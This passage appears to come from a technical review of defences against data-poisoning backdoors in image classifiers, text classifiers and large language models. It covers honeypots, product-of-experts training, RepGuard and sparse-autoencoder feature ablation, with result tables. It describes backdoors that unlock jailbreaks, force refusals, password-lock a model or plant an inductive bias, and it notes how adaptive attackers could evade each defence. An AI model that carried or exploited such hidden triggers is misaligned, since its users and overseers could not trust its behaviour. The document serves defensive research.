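To protect the stem, Wang and colleagues attach a second head that tries to redraw the input image from the representation. All three parts train together on the poisoned data to minimise

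$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}}+\lambda_1\big(\lVert \hat x-x\rVert_2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat x)\big),$$

where L_clf is the usual cross-entropy on the labels, x̂ is the redrawn image, and TV (total variation) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so that smooth images score better. They set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 0.1. A stem that turned the altered 1 into a 5 could not redraw the 1, so the reconstruction task keeps the real content of the image in the representation. Nothing protects the classification head, which is free to learn that the bright pixel means 5.

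The defender then discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on the trusted images. The stem probably still represents the trigger, since redrawing the image requires the bright pixel as well as the strokes. But the trusted images never pair the trigger with the target, so training on them doesn't teach the new head to connect the two.

The tests used a 10% poisoning rate. The trusted set was 5% of the training set on CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) and GTSRB, and 10% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives averages in per cent.

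| Dataset | Attacks | ASR, no defence | ASR, Trap and Replace | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, Trap and Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.95 | 4.75 | 88.54 | 82.93 |
| GTSRB | 9 | 97.94 | 1.41 | 96.38 | 95.23 |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 96.21 | 6.21 | 74.50 | 72.03 |

The highest ASR on CIFAR-10 was 12.66%, for a Trojan attack with a watermark trigger, followed by 10.59% for Blend. In the same test, ABL, which needs no trusted images, had an average ASR of 10.27% and an accuracy of 77.56%.

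The method needs both the reconstruction task and the new head. Against an attack that adds invisible noise to the whole image, a new head on an ordinarily trained stem left the ASR at 99.99%, and the reconstruction task without a new head left it at 99.96%. Together they reduced it to 0.72%. In the other three attacks of this comparison, the ordinary stem was less thoroughly backdoored, and a new head alone gave an ASR of 27–52%.

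The size of the head matters too. Wang and colleagues' default head consists of the last three of the network's 14 layers. When they used only the last layer, the ASR stayed between 96% and 99.99%, because a head that small could not hold the whole backdoor. With five layers, the backdoors still failed, but accuracy dropped to 74–77%, because 2,500 images are too few to train a head that large well. The amount of trusted data affected accuracy much more than security. Against the invisible-noise attack, 250 trusted images gave an ASR of 0.77% and an accuracy of 72.00%, while 1,250 raised the accuracy to 83.31%.

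An attacker who knows the method would try to plant the backdoor in the stem. Wang and colleagues simulated this with the Latent Backdoor Attack, which targets hidden layers. When the attack targeted the layers before the twelfth, its success rate was 4.56% with the reconstruction task and 90.62% without it. However, the attack was designed to survive transfer to a new task and does nothing to evade the reconstruction task. An attacker could look for a trigger that moves the stem's representation towards the target class while still letting the stem reconstruct the image.

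### Honeypots in the lower layers of a language model

Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, which already represents the meaning of sentences and so needs little training to do the real task. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that such a model learns the task before the backdoor. When they adapted ABL to text, at most 15.6% of the examples it isolated were poisoned, and the ASR after unlearning was still 67–91%.

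A classifier trained on a model's lower layers learns the backdoor before the real task. Tang and colleagues poisoned 5% of SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using either the meaningless word "bb" or a biblical writing style as the trigger. They froze the pretrained model RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on each layer's representations. With the lowest layers (0 to 4), the loss became very low on poisoned examples but stayed high on clean ones. With the word trigger, the classifier had fitted the poisoned examples after about 300 steps. Lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and grammar, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to judge whether a review is positive.

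The defence attaches such a classifier to the first layer and trains it during fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues call it a honeypot, after the decoy systems that security engineers set up to attract intruders. It consists of one transformer layer (the standard building block of a language model) and an output layer, and it trains with generalised cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCE}}=\frac{1-f_y(x)^q}{q},$$

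where f_y(x) is the probability that the honeypot gives to the example's label and q is 0.5. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by f_y(x)^q. An example whose label has a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its ordinary influence, and one whose label has a probability of 0.25 keeps only half. The honeypot therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy, which in the lower layers is mostly poison.

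After one epoch of warm-up for the honeypot, the main model trains with a weight on each example that depends on the ratio

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_H(x),y)}{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_T(x),y)}.$$

The numerator of W(x) is the honeypot's current loss on the example, and the denominator is the main model's average loss over the last 100 steps. In the standard version, an example counts fully if W(x) is above a threshold c of 0.1 and not at all if it is below. Suppose the main model is still at chance on a two-label task, with a loss of about 0.69. A poisoned example with a honeypot loss of 0.01 has a ratio of 0.014, so it is excluded from the main model's training. A clean example with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.87 and counts fully.

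The denominator makes this weight more stable than CBD's, which rises as soon as the main model starts to fit a poisoned example. The denominator is a 100-step average, so the main model's loss on a single example has little effect on it. But the average falls as training succeeds, which raises every ratio, so the honeypot has to keep its loss on the poisoned examples very low throughout training.

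#### Results and sensitive settings

All four attacks on SST-2 had an ASR of 100% against undefended RoBERTa. The honeypot reduced this to 6.56% for a trigger word, 7.71% for a trigger sentence, 20.87% for biblical style and 22.90% for a particular sentence structure. The best earlier defence left the style and structure attacks at about 60%. Average accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.15% with the honeypot. The method needs no trusted data. Results were similar on IMDB film reviews, but on OLID, a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, the style and structure triggers still had an ASR of 26–30% across four models.

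An ASR of 20% can occur without a backdoor, because rewriting a sentence can garble its meaning and lead a clean classifier to mislabel it as the target. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BERT on clean SST-2 data, and it gave the target label to 25.22% of the sentences rewritten into the trigger structure. The honeypot's result on SST-2 is close to that rate. On a comparable set of tweets the clean model's rate was only 5.33%, so the 26–30% on OLID probably reflects a surviving backdoor.

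Tang and colleagues state that the style trigger's ASR stays below 15% at all poisoning rates from 2.5% to 12.5%, but their table shows 23.95% at a 7.5% poisoning rate and 28.70% at 12.5%. The word trigger's ASR stayed below 8%.

The defence is sensitive to a few settings. With 200 warm-up steps or fewer on SST-2, the honeypot did not absorb the backdoor and the ASR was 100%, whereas 400 steps lowered it to 8.64%. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the ASR to 34.57% on SST-2 and 46.32% on IMDB, and raising it to 0.4 cut accuracy by six to ten points. Moving the honeypot up to layers 4 to 6 also weakened the defence. The default values worked on all three datasets, but a defender who had to adjust them couldn't measure the ASR to guide the changes.

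Tang and colleagues tested the honeypot against adaptive attacks, using methods that Qi and colleagues had developed to evade detectors. The ASR was 7.56% when they poisoned as few examples as possible, 18.31% when they left the correct label on half the poisoned examples, and 10.23% when they used only three words of the trigger sentence in each training example. Combining all three methods gave 24.90%. Without a defence, the ASR was 90–100%. Leaving correct labels on triggered examples was the most effective single change, presumably because the trigger then predicts the label less reliably and the honeypot fits it less quickly.

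### Multiplying the predictions of two models

Liu and colleagues use a similar small model but replace the weights with a different mechanism. Their method, Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), adapts a technique that researchers had used to stop language models from relying on superficial patterns in their training data. A "trigger-only" model made of the first few layers of a transformer trains together with the full main model. For each example, the trigger-only model gives a probability distribution b over the classes and the main model gives a distribution p. DPoE combines them into

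$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\beta\log b),$$

which multiplies the two probabilities for each class (with b raised to the power β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The loss is the cross-entropy of p̂, and both models learn from it. After training, the defender keeps only the main model.

#### The gradient for two classes

Let p now be the main model's probability for the target class, b the trigger-only model's probability for it, and s the main model's score for the target before the softmax. With two classes,

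$$\hat p=\frac{p\,b^{\beta}}{p\,b^{\beta}+(1-p)(1-b)^{\beta}},\qquad -\frac{\partial(-\log\hat p)}{\partial s}=1-\hat p.$$

So a poisoned example pushes the target score up in proportion to 1 − p̂, instead of 1 − p as in ordinary training.

Suppose the main model gives p = 0.5 on a poisoned example, and the trigger-only model, having detected the trigger, gives b = 0.98. With β = 1, p̂ is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.01) = 0.98. The push is 0.02 instead of 0.5, which is 25 times smaller. The main model learns little from the example because the combined prediction already matches the label. If the trigger-only model gives b = 0.5, as it should on a clean example, then p̂ = p and the push is 0.5, as in ordinary training.

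The coefficient β sets how much weight the trigger-only model's confidence gets. With β = 0.5 the push in the example would be 0.125, and with β = 2 it would be about 0.0004. The defence worked across the range of β that Liu and colleagues tried on OffensEval, a dataset of tweets.

The push on the small trigger-only model's score is β(1 − p̂), so it also shrinks as p̂ approaches 1. Whichever model fits a group of examples first therefore slows the other's learning of them. DPoE relies on the small model fitting the triggers first, while the main model learns what requires more layers.

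The same formula strengthens the push towards a false label if the trigger-only model misses the trigger. On a film review with a false label, that model may follow the review's real meaning and give the target label a probability of only 0.1. Then p̂ = 0.1 and the push on the main model is 0.9, almost twice as strong as without a defence. Weights like CBD's have the same flaw.

#### Denoising, and choosing settings without clean data

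The trigger-only model hides the trigger's effect but not every effect of the false labels, which can also reduce the main model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore add a method for training on mislabelled data, and tested four:

- R-Drop runs each example through the model twice, with different random neurons switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions.
- Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one.
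- Symmetric cross-entropy adds the reverse cross-entropy that HARVEY also uses.
- Re-weighting reduces the influence of examples on which the trigger-only model is very confident.

No method was consistently the best. On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, R-Drop raised accuracy under a word-trigger attack from 89.76% to 94.87%.

DPoE also needs values for β and the other settings, and the defender has neither clean data nor a known trigger to test them on. Liu and colleagues build substitute test sets from the training data. After training, they collect the examples on which the trigger-only model is almost certain of the label (confidence near 1.0) and the main model gives it a low probability (below 0.2, for example). Most of these should be poisoned. They also collect a second set, probably clean, on which the main model is confident and the trigger-only model is not. The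 defender chooses the settings for which the main model's predictions differ from the labels in the first set and match those in the second.

The thresholds are strict because a small set with few mistakes is more useful than a complete one. But if the trigger-only model misses a trigger, examples with that trigger will not appear in the suspect set, and the scores will look good even though the backdoor still works. A low score is also partly guaranteed if the defender tests a main model on examples selected because that model had low confidence on them.

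#### The developers' results

The table gives the ASR followed by the clean accuracy, both in per cent, for BERT on SST-2. The mixed attack uses a poisoning rate of 10% for the sentence-structure trigger and 5% for each of the other two triggers.

| Trigger (poisoning rate) | No defence | Trained on clean data | Product only | Product with R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (5%) | 97.8 / 90.9 | 11.2 / 91.2 | 10.0 / 90.6 | 6.1 / 91.2 |
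| Fixed sentence (5%) | 99.8 / 91.3 | 21.9 / 91.2 | 18.2 / 90.8 | 12.6 / 91.5 |
| Sentence structure (20%) | 95.8 / 89.7 | 25.2 / 91.2 | 29.1 / 89.5 | 23.0 / 88.9 |
| All three mixed (20%) | 96.8 / 89.6 | 20.6 / 91.2 | 28.4 / 89.7 | 12.7 / 89.7 |

In all four rows, DPoE with R-Drop had a lower ASR than a model trained without poison, but its clean accuracy was about 2.3 points lower for sentence structure and 1.4 points lower for the mixture. The ASR with R-Drop was 5–8% on OffensEval and 1–11% on AG News. On the larger model Llama-2-7B, the ASR was at most 8.89% on OffensEval and 19.54% on SST-2, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.5 points. When the training data contained no poison, BERT's accuracy on all three datasets was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

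### Subtle triggers and mixtures of triggers

DPoE did much worse in a later test by Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), two of whom had helped develop it. Their paper, *Two Heads are Better than One*, argues that a single shallow model may be unable to learn a rare-word trigger and a writing-style trigger at the same time, because the first is a feature of a word and the second of a whole sentence. They reimplemented DPoE with R-Drop on BERT and compared it with an extension called Nested Product of Experts (NPoE).

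NPoE replaces the trigger-only model with several small models, four in the tests, and a gate that decides how much each counts for a given example. The gate's weights g₁ to g₄ add up to one, and the combined prediction is

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\log r+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j\log b_j\Big),$$

where r is the main model's prediction and b_j that of the j-th small model. Before the main training, each small model learns to recognise one type of trigger. The defender takes a small set of clean examples, adds triggers of their own to some of them, and trains the model to tell which examples have one. NPoE therefore needs some trusted data, and the defender has to guess what types of trigger an attacker might use.

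Each cell gives the ASR in per cent without a defence, with DPoE and with NPoE. The four-trigger mixture adds a writing-style trigger to the three-trigger mixture.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OffensEval | TREC (types of question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 95.6 / 90.6 / 40.0 | 98.1 / 7.9 / 0.6 | 100 / 87.2 / 4.2 |
| Writing style | 86.4 / 85.1 / 61.3 | 84.1 / 82.7 / 0.6 | 59.6 / 58.1 / 28.8 |
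| Three mixed | 94.8 / 34.6 / 26.0 | 98.7 / 3.1 / 1.5 | 100 / 14.5 / 11.3 |
| Four mixed | 90.0 / 53.7 / 44.7 | 90.8 / 51.1 / 43.6 | 86.2 / 85.2 / 10.8 |

DPoE did almost nothing against the writing-style trigger on any dataset. It also left an ASR of 90.6% for the sentence-structure trigger, compared with 23.0% in the original paper on the same task. Instability may be part of the problem. On TREC, the ASR after DPoE was 87.2% for the sentence-structure trigger but only 14.5% for the mixture of three triggers. Half of the triggered test inputs in that mixture use sentence structure, so if this trigger had worked 87% of the time, the mixed ASR would have been at least 43%. The shallow model evidently captured the trigger in the mixed run but not in the other.

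Graf and colleagues saw that a defender could overlook such a failure, because examples with a missed trigger never enter the suspect set. They therefore also check what share of the training data ends up in that set. An unusually small share compared with other settings suggests that the small models have found only some of the triggers.

NPoE did better than DPoE in every row, but it still left an ASR of 40% or more in four of the twelve cases. The comparison also favours NPoE, since its small models had trained on the same types of trigger that the attacks used. Without training on those types, the ASR for writing style was 81.1% on SST-2, 48.5% on OffensEval and 57.9% on TREC, and the ASR for sentence structure on TREC rose from 4.2% to 99.8%. On SST-2, however, the ASR for sentence structure was higher with that training (40.0%) than without it (12.9%). Graf and colleagues suggest that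 knowledge of one trigger transfers unevenly to others of the same type. They name the number of settings as the method's main limitation.

### A side branch for networks trained from scratch

Both text defences start from a pretrained model, which may make their task easier. In Zhu and colleagues' plots of CIFAR-10 representations, poisoned images were fairly isolated in a pretrained network but mixed with clean ones in a network trained from scratch. Tang and colleagues used a honeypot to reduce the ASR of two simple triggers on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 9–11%, but their network was also pretrained, on ImageNet.

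For networks trained from scratch, *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) lets a full second network absorb the backdoor and uses that network's predictions to select training examples for the network the defender keeps. Zhu and colleagues' Trapping and Removing (TR) uses only a side branch of two or three convolutional layers that connects the input directly to the final classifier. In the first epochs, this branch has a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch.

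The side branch also picks up some easy clean images, and the main branch must be able to learn these later. The weight on the main branch's prediction is therefore

$$w_o=\frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h},$$

where E_o and E_h are the entropies of the predictions of the main and side branches. If the side branch is sure of an image (entropy 0.1) and the main branch is not (entropy 1.9), the main branch gets 95% of the weight and can learn it. With equal, fixed weights the backdoor failed but accuracy was only 82.22%. With 90% of the weight on the main branch, accuracy was 88.71%, but the ASR was 92.28%.

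The entropy weights expose the main branch to poisoned images as well, because the side branch is confident about those too. TR counters this by penalising similar representations and predictions. The penalties are enough for Blend and SIG, but not for WaNet and Dynamic, whose triggers are too complex for the side branch to learn reliably in the early epochs. The main branch has more capacity and can learn the backdoor instead.

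Two further penalties deal with this case. At the end of every epoch, TR records each branch's average representation for every label. It then pushes each branch's representations away from the other branch's average for the label, and pulls the side branch's representations towards its own average. Without these penalties, the ASR was 83.59% for WaNet and 88.34% for Dynamic. With only one of them it was 67–84%, and with both it fell to 1.33% and 1.06%.

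TR needs no trusted data. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 89.40%, compared with 89.78% for undefended models. On clean data, it lowered accuracy from 91.19% to 90.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.33% to 98.90% on GTSRB. By the end of training, the side branch was about 10% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, no better than guessing, so removing it reduced accuracy little. Zhu and colleagues expect TR to have more difficulty with attacks that optimise a trigger with a complex meaning, which the side branch might fail to capture.

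### Models that generate text

All of these methods protect classifiers. Liu and colleagues think that DPoE could extend to text generation but would need substantial adaptation. A classifier's training example has one label, and a small model's confidence in that label is a warning sign of poisoning. A chatbot's answer can have hundreds of tokens, and a small model can predict many of them confidently because it has learned ordinary grammar. Multiplying the two models' predictions token by token could therefore slow the main model's learning of ordinary language as well as the backdoor.

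Backdoor attacks already target text generation. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists triggers that unlock harmful answers, slant a text's sentiment or make a model write exploitable code, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) calls for defences suited to generative models. The defences in both papers deliberately plant a known backdoor instead of using a small component to absorb the unknown one.

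## Removing backdoor features inside large language models during fine-tuning

Honeypots and DPoE protect text classifiers, but a chatbot writes free text, so its output has no single target class. A backdoor meant to cause refusals may produce "I cannot help with that", a long apology or a complaint that the question is unclear. *CleanGen* (2024) notes that an attacker's content can take infinitely many forms. Activation clustering and spectral signatures also search the training data one class at a time, and chat transcripts have no classes.

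The model is also already pretrained. A chat model can already refuse, flatter and explain a dangerous procedure, so a backdoor may only have to connect the trigger to something the model can already do. Tang and colleagues found that a pretrained model can learn its task before the backdoor, which removes the difference in learning speed that ABL exploits. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, also attribute the difficulty to the discrete nature of text. A defender can change a pixel slightly and see how the output changes, but can't make a similarly small change to a word.

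A defender who fine-tunes a pretrained model still has the original version, which was not trained on the suspect data, and can compare the two.

### Separating suspicious features with a mask

The defence *RepGuard* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It scores features in the model's hidden representations by their local consistency and by how far they deviate from one sample to another. A trigger should plausibly stand out on both measures, because it produces the same pattern wherever it occurs but occurs in only a small share of the data.

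From these scores, RepGuard generates a mask that splits each representation into two parts, one for the suspected shortcut features and one for the features that carry the meaning of the text. In the simplest version of this idea, a mask m with entries between 0 and 1 splits a representation h into

$$h=m\odot h+(1-m)\odot h,$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training then pursues several objectives together, so that the model stops relying on the suspicious part but keeps what it needs for the task.

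The tests covered one task in which the backdoor made the model refuse requests and another in which it made the model answer harmful ones (a jailbreak). Across four types of attack, RepGuard lowered the ASR by nearly 80% on average and left performance on clean data almost unchanged.

A later test found a large gap in this protection. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated RepGuard and three other defences on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the others, BEEAR and CROW, look for the separate disturbance that a trigger causes inside a model, and the third, DeCE, changes the training loss. The data were news stories, film reviews and a safety dataset, and the triggers were a rare word, a phrase and a sentence style. Each attack had a dirty-label and a clean-label version. The table gives the average ASR in per cent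 after each defence.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, dirty / clean label | Qwen2.5-7B, dirty / clean label | Gemma-2-9B, dirty / clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 / 90.2 | 10.6 / 84.7 | 13.9 / 87.0 |
| CROW | 15.6 / 90.6 | 10.1 / 85.2 | 13.3 / 87.6 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 / 30.6 | 84.8 / 22.4 | 87.4 / 26.8 |
| DeCE | 59.9 / 63.3 | 51.8 / 57.5 | 56.4 / 60.6 |

In a later test, RepGuard reduced the success of clean-label attacks by about two thirds but hardly affected dirty-label attacks, which still succeeded 74–88% of the time on the safety dataset. This is hard to reconcile with its developers' results on jailbreak backdoors, which normally replace a refusal with a harmful answer and so count as dirty-label. Bias against the method probably doesn't explain the difference, because Niu and another of RepGuard's developers took part in the later test.

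The exact size of the reductions is less certain. The comparison lists the same undefended success rates for all three models, but Zeng and colleagues report lower rates for Llama elsewhere (for example, 61.2% instead of 82.4% for the rare word on the safety dataset). An error of that size would not explain the contrast between the rows.

Backdoor Token Unlearning targets word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer processes them. Fine-tuning on poisoned text changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens in an unusual way. The method identifies those tokens during training and neutralises their embeddings. This suits a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", but it should work less well when the trigger is a writing style or an emotional tone, which has no tokens of its own.

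### Sparse autoencoders

RepGuard has to find suspicious features in representations whose individual entries often mix several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that rewrites a representation r as a much longer vector z in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds r from it:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(r-b)\big),\qquad \hat r=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b.$$

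The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as text in a particular language. For the open model Qwen3-8B, a public SAE represents 4,096 numbers using about 65,000 possible features.

Each feature i also has a decoder direction d_i, the column of W_dec that the feature contributes to the rebuilt representation when it is active. A researcher can therefore test what a feature does by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's own representation, h′ = h + αd_i, where a positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it.

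### Five features that several backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to test whether different backdoors work through the same features. They planted three source backdoors by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-8B on poisoned data. The first made the model give harmful answers. The second, "Watching", replaced the answer with "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". The third, password-locking, made the model refuse every request that lacked a password.

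They then ran 100 triggered prompts through each backdoored model and through the original one, and computed the average change in every feature:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p)-z_i^{\text{original}}(p)\big].$$

For each backdoor, they kept the ten features that changed most in either direction. Five features were on at least two of the three lists. If the lists had been drawn at random from 65,000 features, the chance of even one overlap would have been about 0.5%.

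An overlap could still have a dull explanation. All three backdoors came from the same fine-tuning recipe, and any fine-tuning changes some features. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones. They did this for the three source backdoors and for four others that had played no part in choosing the features:

- a trigger that made the model refuse harmless requests
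- a country name that drew out dangerous advice
- a trigger that flipped the model's judgement of film reviews
- the same review backdoor, planted with BadEdit, which writes the link between trigger and target directly into the model's weights

Each cell gives the reduction in ASR from suppressing the feature, then the share of clean prompts on which amplifying it produced the target behaviour, both in per cent.

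| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password-locking (source) | Refusal | Country | Film reviews, fine-tuned | Film reviews, weight-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
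| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

For each of the three new backdoors introduced by fine-tuning, suppressing one feature removed at least 81% of the attack's success, but it was not always the same feature. Suppressing F25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely and had no effect on the film-review backdoor, while suppressing F33881 nearly stopped the film-review backdoor and removed less than half of the refusals. A defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present would not know which feature to suppress.

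Amplification produced the target behaviour without the trigger in many cases. In the country model, amplifying F3459 led to dangerous advice on 78% of clean prompts. The high figures for film reviews are weaker evidence because there are only two labels, so a model that could no longer classify reviews would also give the target label fairly often.

#### Where the shared features fail

The weight-edited backdoor responded much less, and the best feature reduced its ASR by 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that weight editing only partly uses the shared features. A training-time defence would not encounter this attack, because the attacker edits the weights of a finished model outside the defender's training run, but someone who downloads a model does face it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which prunes neurons from a finished model, includes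 BadEdit and a second editing attack among its four tests.

The result was reversed for password-locking, a backdoor in which the model behaves normally when the prompt contains the password and refuses otherwise. Suppressing the features on prompts with the password had no effect, but amplifying four of the five on prompts without it unlocked the model 83–100% of the time. Amplification therefore did roughly what the password does, and Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features as switching between modes of behaviour without carrying harmful content themselves. A defender who assumes that these features are harmful and should stay off would be wrong about password-locking.

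The features also did not control an inductive backdoor, in which a model generalises from the training data to a rule that the data never states. Training prompts dated 2027 came with Israeli content, and those dated 2024 to 2026 came with dishes from random other countries. When asked for the best intelligence agency in the world in a prompt dated 2027, the resulting model favoured Mossad. The five shared features barely activated. Only two features controlled the bias consistently, and both responded to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

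Two other findings suggest that the overlap is not an artefact of the SAE. Without using an SAE, Mahmoud and colleagues took the average difference between one backdoored model's representations of triggered and clean prompts, and subtracted that direction from the other models. This lowered the ASR of the refusal backdoor by 77% but did not affect the fine-tuned film-review backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that known and unknown backdoors cluster in a model's representations.

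The shared structure is only moderately useful for detecting triggered prompts. A classifier using ten features of the jailbreak backdoor detected triggered prompts for other backdoors with an average AUC between 0.60 and 0.81 on six models. The best single feature for each backdoor did better (0.70–0.87), but picking it requires examples of that backdoor. On the weight-edited backdoor, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing.

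### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

To turn the five features into a training-time defence, Mahmoud and colleagues used Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), an existing method for stopping a model from learning through chosen concepts. Put the decoder directions of the five features side by side as the columns of a matrix D. Whenever the model processes a training example, CAFT replaces the representation h at the chosen layer with

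$$h'=h-D(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}h,$$

which removes everything in h that lies along the five directions and leaves the rest alone. After fine-tuning, the defender takes the projection out and uses the model normally.

Suppose a representation has two entries and the unwanted direction is d = (1, 0). A prompt with the trigger gives h = (4, 1), and the same prompt without it gives h = (0, 1). Projecting out d turns both into (0, 1), so later layers cannot use this direction to answer the triggered prompt differently. The loss no longer depends on the first entry, so its gradient there is zero, and training does not push the model to encode the trigger in that entry.

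The model can still learn the backdoor through the other 4,091 dimensions of Qwen3-8B at that layer, which the projection leaves unchanged. The defence depends on the shared features being the easiest way to learn the backdoor, and on the other ways being too slow for it to form before training ends. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for one epoch. CAFT removes a short list of directions chosen beforehand, whereas CBD tries to keep the main model separate from everything a backdoored model has learned from the actual poisoned data.

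On Qwen3-8B, CAFT lowered the ASR as follows:

| Backdoor | Role in choosing the features | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | source | 95.00% | 3.03% |
| Watching | source | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Country | held out | 89.00% | 2.02% |
| Film reviews | held out | 100.00% | 8.57% |

The last two rows matter most, since a real defender wouldn't have the attacker's backdoor when choosing the features. Results on Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and the larger Qwen3 models were broadly similar, but refusal backdoors were harder to suppress, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to their overlap with the model's legitimate ability to refuse. On Gemma-3-4B the country backdoor only fell from 32.32% to 29.20%, though it had not worked well to begin with.

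Mahmoud and colleagues ran CAFT on the Gemma models at a learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of their usual value, because training was more stable at that rate. If the ordinary runs used the usual rate, slower learning may account for part of the difference.

They checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Average scores after CAFT were within two points of those after ordinary fine-tuning on all five models tested. However, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B averaged about 25% with either method, which is what guessing would give, so their scores cannot show whether CAFT damaged them. The comparison also omits Qwen3-8B, which had the clearest reductions in ASR. The evidence that CAFT preserves ability therefore comes only from the two Gemma models and Llama, which averaged between 50% and 69%.

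#### What the defender needs beforehand

As Mahmoud and colleagues say, CAFT needs neither the trigger nor any poisoned samples from the attack it has to stop. But finding the features to remove requires planting backdoors in copies of the model, recording their triggered behaviour and comparing them with a clean reference. Features are specific to an SAE, so F33881 in the Qwen3-8B dictionary does not correspond to F33881 in Llama's, and the search has to be repeated for every model. Each model also needs an SAE, and good public ones exist for only some models and layers.

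A clean reference model is easier to obtain during fine-tuning than afterwards. Li and Kim object to removal methods that assume one, because someone who downloads a suspicious model may have nothing to compare it with. A defender who does the fine-tuning already has the starting model, although this helps only if that model is clean.

Choosing the practice backdoors is harder. Mahmoud and colleagues say that unrepresentative ones could cause the search to miss important features, as with the inductive backdoor. NPoE has a similar weakness with text classifiers, because the defender must also guess what an attacker might do. Mahmoud and colleagues have not tested CAFT against an attacker who knows which directions the defender removes. Such an attacker could penalise those directions when designing the poisoned examples.

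### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors use different features

Zeng and colleagues also used SAEs, in order to explain why the defences in their comparison each worked on only one type of attack. Where Mahmoud and colleagues look for the same features in different backdoors, they look at the role that each feature plays. They give a clean and a poisoned model the same input with and without the trigger, which makes four conditions. In each they measure the margin g, the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the correct one. The total shift that the backdoor causes then splits into three parts:

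$$\underbrace{g_{PT}-g_{CC}}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{(g_{CT}-g_{CC})}_{\text{trigger alone}}+\underbrace{(g_{PC}-g_{CC})}_{\text{weights alone}}+\text{interaction}.$$

The first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the input (clean or triggered). For a dirty-label attack with a phrase trigger on Gemma-2-9B, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone almost nothing, and the interaction between the two 18.2. The interaction made up at least 86.6% of the shift in all three dirty-label attacks analysed this way.

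They then took the features that contributed most to the shift and sorted them into four types by their average activation in the four conditions. The table shows one example of each.

| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
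| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

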